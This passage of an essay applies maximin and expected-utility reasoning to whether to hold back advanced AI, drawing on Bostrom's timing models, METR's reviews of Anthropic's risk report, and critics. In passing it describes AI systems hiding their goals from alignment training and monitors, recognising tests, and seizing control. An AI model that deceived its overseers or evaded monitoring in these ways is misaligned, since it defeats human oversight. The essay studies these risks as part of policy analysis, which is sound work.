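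The optimist's estimate is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2.2%. The pessimist's is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 58%, which is about 26 times as high even though neither person is certain of anything. The thresholds in the earlier examples were 5% and 40%. The optimist's estimate is below both and the pessimist's is above both, so in either case the optimist would proceed and the pessimist would hold back.

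The result is especially sensitive to stories in which a person is very confident. If the optimist's confidence in alignment rises from 80% to 90%, the chance that alignment fails falls by half, and so does the probability of destruction. Raising the chance of a cultural plateau from 20% to 30% reduces the probability of destruction by only an eighth.

It is also easy to forget that the stories are connected. A system that hides its goals well enough to defeat alignment training may also be good at hiding from monitors. Suppose the optimist is 80% confident in safety measures in general but only 30% confident that they would work once alignment had failed. The 30% figure belongs in the formula, and it raises the result from 2.2% to 7.8%.

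The model therefore can't turn weak evidence into a reliable probability, but it shows where people disagree. The optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of about 1.6 over the two plateaus combined, but by a factor of 16 over alignment and safety. They would learn more by discussing whether engineers can control a powerful system than whether anyone will build one.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

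The model also assumes that one successful story is enough to end the danger. Vredenburgh questions this using the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the risk of a sudden event that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, such as a powerful AI seizing control. An accumulative risk builds up as people use AI throughout politics, the economy and the military, and the systems they depend on become more fragile. Eventually a shock that society could once have survived causes a collapse.

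Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Banks can reduce their cash reserves for decades without obvious harm, because a bank that runs short can borrow from others. Once reserves fall low enough, one shock can bring down the whole system.

If a technical plateau kept AI from becoming powerful enough to seize control, people could still put weaker AI into every important institution. The formula therefore leaves out some ways humanity could be destroyed. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an accumulative catastrophe even if one of the four stories succeeds. The optimist's total becomes 2.2% + (97.8% × 5%), or about 7.1%, which is above the 5% threshold.

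The added 5% is harder to support with evidence than any of the original inputs. Before the tipping point, a fragile system can look much like a sound one, and a lack of accidents is weak evidence about how close it is to collapse. Central banks now use stress tests to estimate how a sudden shock would affect banks. Vredenburgh suggests developing similar methods for AI and society, but thinks much more work is needed.

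### What evaluators can certify

Evaluators might still be able to judge today's AI systems, even if nobody can predict the whole century. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the AI company Anthropic assesses the risk from its own models. It bases this assessment on a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. These judgements are expressed in words rather than numbers, so nobody can multiply them as in the survival-stories model. The report also lists ways these claims could be wrong. For example, capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

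The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the success of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic reviewed the text and could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during that process.

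METR had much more access for a second review, of the risks of AI automating research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that this kind of risk was "very low".

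These reviews give some evidence of low risk, but only for models that existed in July. If those models were safe mainly because they were weak, the reviews give little evidence about the risk from stronger ones. As Kinniment and colleagues warn, the capabilities that matter are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

METR's conclusion is compatible with much more alarming statements, because those are about what may happen next. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate for the next ten years.

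Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful systems might try to seize control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass such tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months. Long-range forecasts are sometimes easier than short-range ones. Scientists can't predict next month's weather, but they can predict the climate decades ahead because they have a well-tested theory of how it behaves. Nobody has a comparable theory for machines more capable than humans.

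### Whether a rough number is better than none

Sunstein asks whether the probability that AI will produce horrific harm in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. People who rely on frequencies can't answer, because there are no past cases to count. He doubts that Bayesians have any basis for an answer either.

Whether or not rational people always have probabilities, a Bayesian can reply that a rough number is more useful than none. A government must either restrict AI or allow it, and either choice depends on some view of the danger. If officials state that view as a number, others can criticise it, compare it with new evidence and ask how it was reached. The optimist and the pessimist could trace their disagreement to alignment and safety only because they wrote down their inputs.

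Rough probability estimates are a poor basis for close decisions. If the threshold for holding back is a 5% probability of catastrophe, a person who estimates 4% will proceed and a person who estimates 6% will not. No available evidence can distinguish 4% from 6%, so the policy would depend on an arbitrary difference.

A middle view, which Sunstein's bounded uncertainty allows for, is to accept only a range of probabilities. It takes less evidence to defend the claim that the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1% than the claim that it is 7%. But somebody still has to choose the ends of the range. The survey medians are a poor guide to them, because a median gives the middle respondent's estimate and doesn't show which figures the evidence rules out.

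### Why ignorance favours neither side

Some people treat the lack of a reliable probability as a reason to proceed. The economist Tyler Cowen made an influential argument of this kind in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He argues that nobody foresaw the final effects of fire or the printing press, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that people who reason their way to a particular disaster wrongly believe they can predict the future. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely, and thinks society should go ahead with AI while continuing to work on alignment.

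Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will turn out fine. Alexander imagines that astronomers see an enormous alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but that would not be a good reason to relax.

Alexander is right that the conclusion doesn't follow. Catastrophe can be fairly likely even if every specific scenario is unlikely. If there are 100 equally likely scenarios and 30 of them end in extinction, each has a probability of 1%, but the chance of extinction is 30%. Cowen's better argument is that people have developed many powerful technologies and survived them all. But this is evidence about the probability of catastrophe, so the argument doesn't rest on ignorance. The evidence is also limited, because none of those technologies could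 form its own goals, and we could not have observed a history in which one of them killed everyone.

Ignorance alone is not a reason for alarm either. Alexander suggests that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a 50% chance. This is the equal-probabilities rule again, and its answer changes when someone describes the same possibilities in more detail. The starship is frightening partly because people already know that its builders must be far more powerful than humans. If astronomers had instead detected an unfamiliar kind of dust, they would be just as ignorant of its effects but much less worried.

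This means that the probability condition alone can't support holding back. When the condition holds, it removes the objection that someone using maximin is discarding useful information. The positive reasons for caution have to come from Rawls's other two conditions and from evidence that the threat is credible.

### Credible threats and bare possibilities

Gardiner's credibility requirement keeps maximin from applying to every imaginable disaster. Expected utility can need a similar limit when the stakes are enormous. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks this figure deserves serious weight, but he won't treat it as decisive because, like Pascal's wager, it relies on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss.

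The results become stranger if the calculation includes future generations. Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives. On some of his larger estimates, which include people living in other galaxies, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction is equivalent to trillions of deaths. A person who accepted such calculations without setting a floor on probability could justify almost any policy by imagining a large enough disaster.

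Suppose that a stranger threatens to kill 10⁴⁰ people by magic unless someone gives him a wallet. A sensible person ignores the threat because it is a bare possibility. Nobody can prove that the stranger is lying, but there is no known way for him to carry out the threat, nobody has observed anything like it, and he might just as easily kill those people because he got the wallet.

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might start a reaction that would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They had a physical mechanism in mind that they could investigate. According to Häggström, three of them studied the problem and found ignition very unlikely, but wrote that further work was highly desirable. The test went ahead, and scientists now know that ignition was impossible. The threat was credible at the time, but a credible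 threat can turn out to be false, and better evidence can rule it out.

AI catastrophe is much closer to the nuclear case than to the stranger's threat. Häggström describes a mechanism for it, and researchers have observed parts of that mechanism. He cites laboratory experiments and cases in ordinary use where AI systems behaved in ways their developers had tried to prevent. Cotra describes a wave of such incidents in 2026, after which OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Nobody has yet observed an AI able to take over the world. METR's reviewers relied on that fact when they judged the current risk to be low, but further progress could produce such an AI.

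In the survival-stories model, lowering the probability of AI catastrophe to the floor of one in a million requires being about 97% sure of each of the four stories, even assuming that the previous ones have failed. Someone would have to be almost certain that technical obstacles will stop AI, almost certain of a ban if they don't, and equally sure about alignment and safety after that. The evidence from evaluators falls far short of supporting that confidence.

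### How far the condition holds at the end of 2026

The probability condition holds in part. No single figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is reliable, but there is enough evidence to reject figures close to zero, and nobody has shown that catastrophe is nearly certain. A range from 1% to 50% would include every median in the surveys and about three-quarters of the safety leaders' answers. This range is a judgement about which probabilities the evidence does not rule out, and a careful person could defend somewhat different limits.

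How much people lose by holding back determines whether a range this wide settles the choice. The thresholds of 40% and 5% both fall inside the range, so in either case someone maximising expected utility would not know whether to hold back. Holding back would be the better choice across the whole range only if people lost so little by it that the threshold fell below 1%.

The condition also applies more strongly to some decisions than to others. Outside reviewers with access to internal information judged the risk from models that existed in July 2026 to be low, so a company deciding whether to keep using those models has some evidence. It has far less evidence when deciding whether to train a much more powerful model.

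Better tests could narrow the range, but they would have to predict how a more capable model will behave before anyone builds it, and outside evaluators would have to confirm several such predictions. Forecasts of smaller disasters could also help. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gives 70%. Researchers could use such events to find out which forecasters understand the dangers, although skill at predicting accidents may not carry over to predicting extinction. An AI that tried to seize control outside a test would be strong evidence against the low end of the range. Evidence that models behave well only when they recognise a test would widen the range, because it would undermine many of the results that now seem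 reassuring.

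## Testing how much is given up by holding back

Sunstein points out that a policy that removed the worst cases of AI would also give up extraordinary gains. Under Rawls's gains condition, maximin is reasonable only if the people affected would care very little about that loss. This condition is the most disputed of the three for AI, because the gains could include cures for fatal diseases as well as extra wealth. For someone who maximises expected utility, the size of the loss also determines whether knowing that the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 50% is enough to settle the choice.

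### A comparison of life expectancies

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses years of life to measure the loss from holding back. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine improves radically. He counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work.

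His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

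(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the limit falls to about 33%.

The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is in each case. With a constant death rate *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*, so launching now is better when

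*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

If life after the launch is twice as good, the two limits rise from 97% to 98.6% and from 33% to 67%.

These results can be converted to the scale of the earlier decision table, where a successful future was worth 100 and catastrophe 0. If 1,400 years are worth 100, then 40 years are worth about 3. The table's 60 would suit a much weaker technology that lengthened the average remaining life from 40 years to about 67.

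In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he chose 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. The limit also covers only the risk of death. A permanent loss of human control that left people alive would be an AI catastrophe, but the model gives it no separate value. One commenter worries about inescapable servitude, which could be worse than death. Allowing for such outcomes would lower the limit.

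### What extra years are worth

The 97% limit depends on treating 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom relaxes this assumption in two ways. He discounts the future at 3% a year, so a year of life counts for less the later it comes. He also lets each extra year add less value than the one before. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately.

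For diminishing value, Bostrom uses the formula

*u* = *y*^(1−*γ*)/(1 − *γ*)

where *y* is the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years and *γ* measures how quickly extra years lose value. His main estimate of *γ*, from studies of health choices, is 0.26. His tables cover only selected levels of risk, but the formulas in his appendices give an exact limit for each set of assumptions.

| Assumptions | Value of never launching, if a successful launch is worth 100 | Highest risk at which launching now is better |
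|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all counted equally | 3 | 97% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discounting | 56 | 44% |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | 28 | 72% |
| The same, with diminishing value as well | 39 | 61% |
| 60 years, all counted equally | 67 | 33% |
| 60 years, 3% discounting | 85 | 15% |

Discounting alone raises the value of never launching from 3 to 56. Much of the case for taking enormous risks therefore depends on centuries of life that are far in the future. But even in the last row, people who never launch give up 15% of what they could have had, so it is hard to say that they care "very little, if anything" about the gains.

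The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a utilitarian planner decides how long to run AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer (the curvature of utility). The planner tolerates much more total risk if AI also reduces deaths from other causes.

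Jones's result helps explain why the gains condition is harder to meet for AI than in the original position, where the gains were mostly wealth and social advantage. If AI offered only more wealth, people who were already comfortable might come close to meeting the condition. But AI might also extend healthy life, and another decade of it is worth a great deal even to a rich person.

Each extra year of life can also add less value than the one before, and a higher *γ* makes that value fall faster. With no discounting, the highest acceptable risk for a 1,400-year life is 93% when *γ* is 0.26, 83% when it is 0.5, and 30% when it is 0.9. When *γ* is 1 or more, Bostrom's formula makes immediate death infinitely bad, so the chooser refuses any risk of it, much as a maximin chooser would.

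Some people might meet the gains condition because they hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that living far beyond about 70 adds little to a life. He thinks people with this view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now often come with it, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but weaker evidence that they want another thousand years. It did not test whether they would risk everyone's life to get them.

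### When to launch

Launching immediately and never launching are not the only options. If safety research lowers the risk over time, people can wait for a safer launch, but some of them will die while they wait. Bostrom's first timing model balances these effects. For a launch after *t* years, expected remaining life is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first term is the expected years of life before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the life expectancy afterwards. *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces that risk, *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. The table gives some of the launch dates that maximise *E*(*t*), and the last column adds 3% discounting.

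| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 50%, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Never |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 29 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year, so at 10% a year a risk of 20% becomes 18% after one year. The longest waits are justified when research works at a moderate pace, because waiting is pointless if research achieves nothing and a long wait is unnecessary if it works very quickly. A fuller model assumes 3% discounting, life twice as good after launch, and diminishing value. In that model, a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year justifies a wait of 1.1 years.

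Bostrom thinks safety research would go fastest just after developers had built a system capable enough to launch, because they could then study the system itself. In one scenario, such a system exists today, and research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, and the risk falls to about 10% by the end of it. If the system is five years away and developers could speed up its arrival, the best plan in the model, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build it at once and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

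The advice depends on developers stopping once they have the system, when commercial pressure to release it would be strongest. It also assumes they can build and study a dangerous system without losing control of it. Someone who expects catastrophe to begin during training or internal testing has much less reason to hurry.

Bostrom also models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests can rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they help identify very risky systems. In his model, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. An advocate of expected utility therefore has a reason to prefer a delay that lasts until the system meets a standard over a delay of fixed length.

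### The price of a year's delay

The following calculation uses Bostrom's formula for *E*(*t*), without discounting, to find how much a delay must reduce the risk to justify the lives lost by waiting. Bostrom does not make this calculation himself.

Suppose that launching today has a 20% risk. Expected remaining life is then 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 years. At a death rate of 1 in 40, about 97.5% of people survive a year's delay, and the average person lives about 0.99 years during it. The delay breaks even when

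0.99 + 0.975 × (1 − *p*) × 1,400 = 1,120

which gives a new risk *p* of about 18.05%. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 1.95 percentage points.

The annual death rate of 1 in 40 is much higher than the real one. In a world of 8.2 billion people, it would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom cites. The real rate is about 62 million deaths a year, or 0.76% of the population. At that rate, the delay has to lower the risk by only 0.54 percentage points.

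| Risk of launching today | Cut needed at 1 death in 40 a year | Cut needed at 170,000 deaths a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.33 points | 0.65 points |
| 20% | 1.95 points | 0.54 points |
| 50% | 1.19 points | 0.31 points |

The first column of results agrees with Bostrom's appendices. When a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, a year's delay cuts it by 2 percentage points, just over the 1.95 needed to justify the delay. Waiting a year should therefore be slightly better than launching now, and Bostrom's best launch date for this case is eight months away.

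A constant rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average for the years people have left, but it has too many deaths happening early. Real death rates are low for the young and climb steeply with age, so the daily figure is the better guide to a delay of a year or two. Over several decades it would be too low, because the people alive today would grow old.

With the lower death rate in Bostrom's formula, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from eight months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long because people age in the meantime, but his recommendation to launch within months in such cases depends a good deal on a simplification about when people die.

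People can try to judge whether a year of extra safety work would remove about a tenth of the risk of AI catastrophe, or about a thirty-seventh of it at the lower death rate. Nobody can measure the risk itself to within two percentage points, let alone half a point.

### Consent and people's actual preferences

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he finds excessive, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. This objection would stand even if every number in Bostrom's model were right, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even if the operation would raise the patient's life expectancy.

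People who die during a delay have not consented to it either, but most moral views treat exposing someone to a new risk of death differently from failing to provide a cure that does not yet exist. A majority vote would make a launch more legitimate, but it would still expose a large minority to a risk they had rejected, and it would not give each person the choice a patient has about treatment.

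Häggström also doubts that people want what the model maximises. He expects that an average person would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, let alone 20% or 95%, in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is his guess, not a survey result. If he is right, people either care much less about extra centuries than Bostrom assumes or do not believe they could live that long. The first explanation would bring them close to meeting the gains condition. The second would not, because people who think such long lives are impossible may still want them badly.

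In the *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thread, Bostrom concedes part of this. He studies the exclusive focus on existing people as one component of a more complicated moral view, and does not endorse it as the correct one. The paper also disclaims support for any particular policy, which Häggström considers a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. The disclaimer is logically fair, but it means nobody can cite the 97% figure alone as a reason to proceed.

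### The comparison with killing 97% of people

Another critic in the thread starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his model could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The critic compares two deals. The first carries a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. Under the second, someone kills 97% of people for certain, and the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is 42 years under both, slightly more than the current 40, so the simple model favours either deal over doing nothing.

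Most people would find the second deal horrifying. The critic argues that the first is even worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because it would probably end humanity, while the survivors of the second could have children and rebuild. A person who rejects the second deal should therefore also reject the first.

According to the answer in the thread, the simple model shows only that life expectancy rises and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out fairness and the diminishing value of extra years. Another part of the answer is that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers match. A lottery would also leave some people dead and others with enormously long lives, and many people object to unequal outcomes as well as to unequal chances.

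The critic replies that the same comparison applies to the later models at lower levels of risk. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching is optimal in the first timing model when the risk is still 32%. The corresponding deal would kill about a third of humanity.

The distinction between killing people and allowing progress may excuse a government that declines to stop a technology, but it is a weaker excuse for a company that builds and launches the system, because the company creates the risk itself. The comparison with killing people shows that a rise in average life expectancy is not enough to justify a policy, because the average doesn't reflect who dies, who causes the deaths, or whether anyone survives. It doesn't prove that every gamble with everyone's life is wrong, since people accept small shared risks, such as those from power stations, that they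 would never accept as a plan to kill a fixed number of people.

### Existing people and future generations

Bostrom counts only existing people, and this has a large effect on his results. One commenter reran the first timing model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the launch moves from eight months to 11 years away, and existing people can still expect about 1,008 years of life. Every launch date in Bostrom's main table becomes at least four years later.

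A rough calculation shows that giving future people even a little weight makes delay much easier to justify. If each of the 10¹⁶ future people on Earth in Bostrom's conservative estimate lives for 73 years, there are about 89 million future years of life for every person now alive. If each of those years counts a thousandth as much as a year of an existing person's life, a year's delay at a 20% risk needs to lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points to be worthwhile, compared with 1.95 when future people count for nothing.

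The same reasoning doesn't support a permanent ban, which would also deprive future people of the benefits of superintelligence that humans could control. If their lives would be 35 times longer with it, counting them in the choice between launching now and never launching leaves the limit on acceptable risk at 97%. A delay is different because it takes almost nothing from distant generations and may greatly improve their chance of existing. The calculation also assumes that humanity survives the delay, so it is weaker if other dangers could cause extinction in the meantime.

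Some economists and philosophers who consider the interests of humanity as a whole have reached less extreme results than Bostrom's. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. According to Binder, selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk than that, which gives developers a reason to launch before it is in humanity's interest.

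The case for delay doesn't require a duty to bring possible people into existence. Many people deny that anyone has such a duty, and on their view a person who is never born loses nothing. But people can still want humanity to continue, as they want their language or their city to continue. A commenter in the thread suggests asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. The politicians would probably call it a catastrophe, although no existing person's life would be shorter.

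Another commenter replies that people's behaviour shows little sign of strong concern for the distant future. Families are having fewer children, and governments spend most of their money on people alive now. This is good evidence against giving future people equal weight, but it is compatible with a weight of one in a thousand. A weight of zero is also hard to reconcile with Rawls's framework, since the parties in the original position do not know which generation they belong to.

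### Priority for the people who are worst off

The best launch date for people alive today depends partly on how long they expect to live. In Bostrom's first timing model, with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, someone who expects to live five more years does best if the launch happens now, and would still prefer that at any risk up to about 65%. Someone who expects to live 60 more years does best to wait about four years. Poverty and suffering also favor an earlier launch, because people whose lives are going badly have less to lose and more to gain.

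Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worst-off people favors an earlier launch than counting everyone equally does. But applying maximin to a policy's possible outcomes counts against launching, because the worst outcome of launching is that everyone dies. Rawls took care to separate these two principles.

Combining them does not resolve the conflict. Suppose a government judges each possible future by how long its worst-off person will live. Even if the government holds back, somebody will die of disease tomorrow. Extinction tomorrow would be no worse for that person, so by this rule extinction would be hardly any worse than ordinary life. Anyone who uses maximin against AI risk therefore has to judge a future by more than how its worst-off person fares.

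The argument for launching early on behalf of the poor and the sick also depends on their receiving the benefits. Bostrom averages the gains over everyone and mostly sets aside the question of who would get them. A commenter asks what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires could afford the treatments. If they alone lived for 1,400 years, average human life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. The poor and the sick, who have the strongest claim to an early launch, would then have taken the same risk of death without getting the treatments.

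### Which ways of holding back meet the condition

The same formula gives a value for delays of different lengths. The figures below assume that humans can control superintelligence, and use a scale where a successful launch today is worth 100.

| Version of holding back | Value at 1 death in 40 a year | Value at 170,000 deaths a day |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | 98 | 99 |
| Ten-year delay | 79 | 93 |
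| Never building | 3 | Not applicable, since the rate would rise as people aged |

A policy of never building superintelligence fails the gains condition for anyone who thinks superintelligence could greatly extend healthy life and who would want that. Rawls's later, looser wording doesn't change this, because the loss can still be large even if life without superintelligence is satisfactory.

A delay of a year or two comes much closer to meeting the condition, provided that it ends. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become permanent. If a one-year delay had a 10% chance of becoming permanent, its value at the higher death rate would fall from 98 to about 88, so the risk of never restarting would reduce the value several times as much as the year itself. A delay tied to a safety standard therefore needs a standard that a safe system could pass.

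The loss also depends on what else people hold back. A commenter in the thread objects that superintelligence is not the only route to large medical gains, since narrower AI systems and ordinary research could provide some of them. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a longer wait. In his scenario where a capable system already exists and the starting risk is 50%, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 years if death rates first fall to those of healthy 20-year-olds. A policy that restricted only the most dangerous systems and let medical AI continue would give up less than a general halt and raise the guaranteed minimum.

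No version meets Rawls's strict wording for everyone. At present death rates, about 62 million people would die during a one-year delay, and some of them might have lived if a launch had gone well. A government acting as their trustee cannot claim that they care little about the gains, but it can argue that most people would lose little from a short delay and that those who would lose most could also die if the launch goes wrong.

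## Testing whether holding back avoids the unacceptable outcomes

Rawls's third condition holds only if proceeding could end in something people could hardly accept and holding back could not. Few people would dispute that extinction or a permanent loss of control is unacceptable, and there is enough evidence to treat either as a credible result of proceeding. It is harder to show that holding back is safe. The decision tables have mostly given holding back a guaranteed outcome worth 60 or 95. If holding back could also end in catastrophe, there is no guaranteed minimum, and maximin gives no reason to hold back.

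In some debates about precaution, this part of the condition is easy to meet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the political philosopher Catriona McKinnon's argument that unnecessary precautions against climate change would waste money, while taking none could, at worst, make survival on Earth very difficult or impossible. The case for holding back on AI is similar only if the worst result of waiting is a loss of benefits.

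### When the precaution could also cause a catastrophe

Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle applies to AI. If the mere possibility that AI will destroy humanity is enough to require a ban, then the mere possibility that a ban will destroy humanity is enough to forbid one. For example, a ban might leave people without a vaccine that only advanced AI could have designed in time.

A supporter could amend the principle to apply only when the remedy can't itself cause a catastrophe. *Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay on Manson and Gardiner, points out that nobody can rule out a catastrophe from any remedy. As a result, the amended principle no longer contradicts itself but never recommends anything.

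*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012) makes a similar objection to maximin. No action can eliminate the risk of extinction. At any moment, a change in the structure of empty space that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago might reach Earth and destroy it. Extinction is therefore the worst outcome of every option, so someone following maximin can choose between options only by what people would enjoy before extinction. Bostrom writes that, on this reasoning, everyone ought to "start partying as if there were no tomorrow", which he finds implausible.

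The result is especially awkward for supporters of precaution. A maximin chooser who accepted Bostrom's premise would stop funding safety research, because it does no good if everyone is about to die.

### The running example with a dangerous pause

Suppose holding back has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, whether or not humans could have controlled advanced AI. The other numbers are the same as in the first table, and *p* is still the probability that proceeding ends in catastrophe.

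| Option | Worst outcome | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 100 − 100*p* |
| Hold back, with no danger | 60 | 60 |
| Hold back, with a 10% chance of catastrophe | 0 | 54 |

Now that holding back also carries a chance of catastrophe, it ties with proceeding under maximin, and would do so even if that chance were one in a trillion. An expected-utility chooser makes only a small adjustment. Holding back is now worth 0.9 × 60, or 54, so proceeding is better when *p* is below 46%, up from 40%. If holding back safely is worth 95 instead of 60, the same danger raises the threshold from 5% to 14.5%.

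These thresholds change only because the danger comes from holding back. Suppose instead that an asteroid has a 10% chance of destroying humanity under either option. Proceeding is then worth 0.9 × (100 − 100*p*), holding back is still worth 54, and the threshold returns to 40%. A danger present under both options, such as Bostrom's disaster from a remote galaxy, does not change which option has the higher expected utility, but it still makes their worst outcomes equal.

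### Ways to break the tie

Gardiner's restriction to credible threats rules out invented stories about what a ban might cause, but not asteroid impacts, whose mechanism is well understood. The chooser therefore has to exclude asteroid impacts for being too unlikely. That is reasonable, since scientists have good evidence about how often large asteroids hit Earth, but it relies on probabilities, which the rule is supposed to work without.

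The restriction also means ignoring some real threats. Bostrom warns that when an analysis finds a tiny probability of disaster, most of the danger may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose scientists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that they have made a serious error and the risk is actually 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure. People's intuitions about what is harmful are no more reliable. Turner and Hartzell give the example of forest fires, which people believed for many years always damaged the environment.

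Another way to break a tie is to compare the next-worst outcomes, which works for dangers that both options share. There are three cases: the disaster from space happens, it doesn't and humans can't control AI, or it doesn't and they can. Proceeding gives 0, 0 and 100 in these cases, while holding back gives 0, 60 and 60. The worst outcome is 0 either way, but the next-worst is 0 for proceeding and 60 for holding back, so the chooser holds back.

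When holding back is also dangerous, the same method can favour proceeding. A pause may or may not end in disaster, and humans may or may not be able to control AI, which makes four cases. From worst to best, proceeding gives 0, 0, 100 and 100, and holding back gives 0, 0, 60 and 60. The two options first differ in their third-worst outcome, where proceeding is better, so the chooser proceeds. If someone then divides loss of control into a sudden takeover and a gradual one, there are six cases. Proceeding gives 0 in four of them and holding back gives 0 in only three, so the chooser now holds back, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. The choice depends on how the cases are divided, as it did with equal probabilities, and this makes the method a poor basis for policy.

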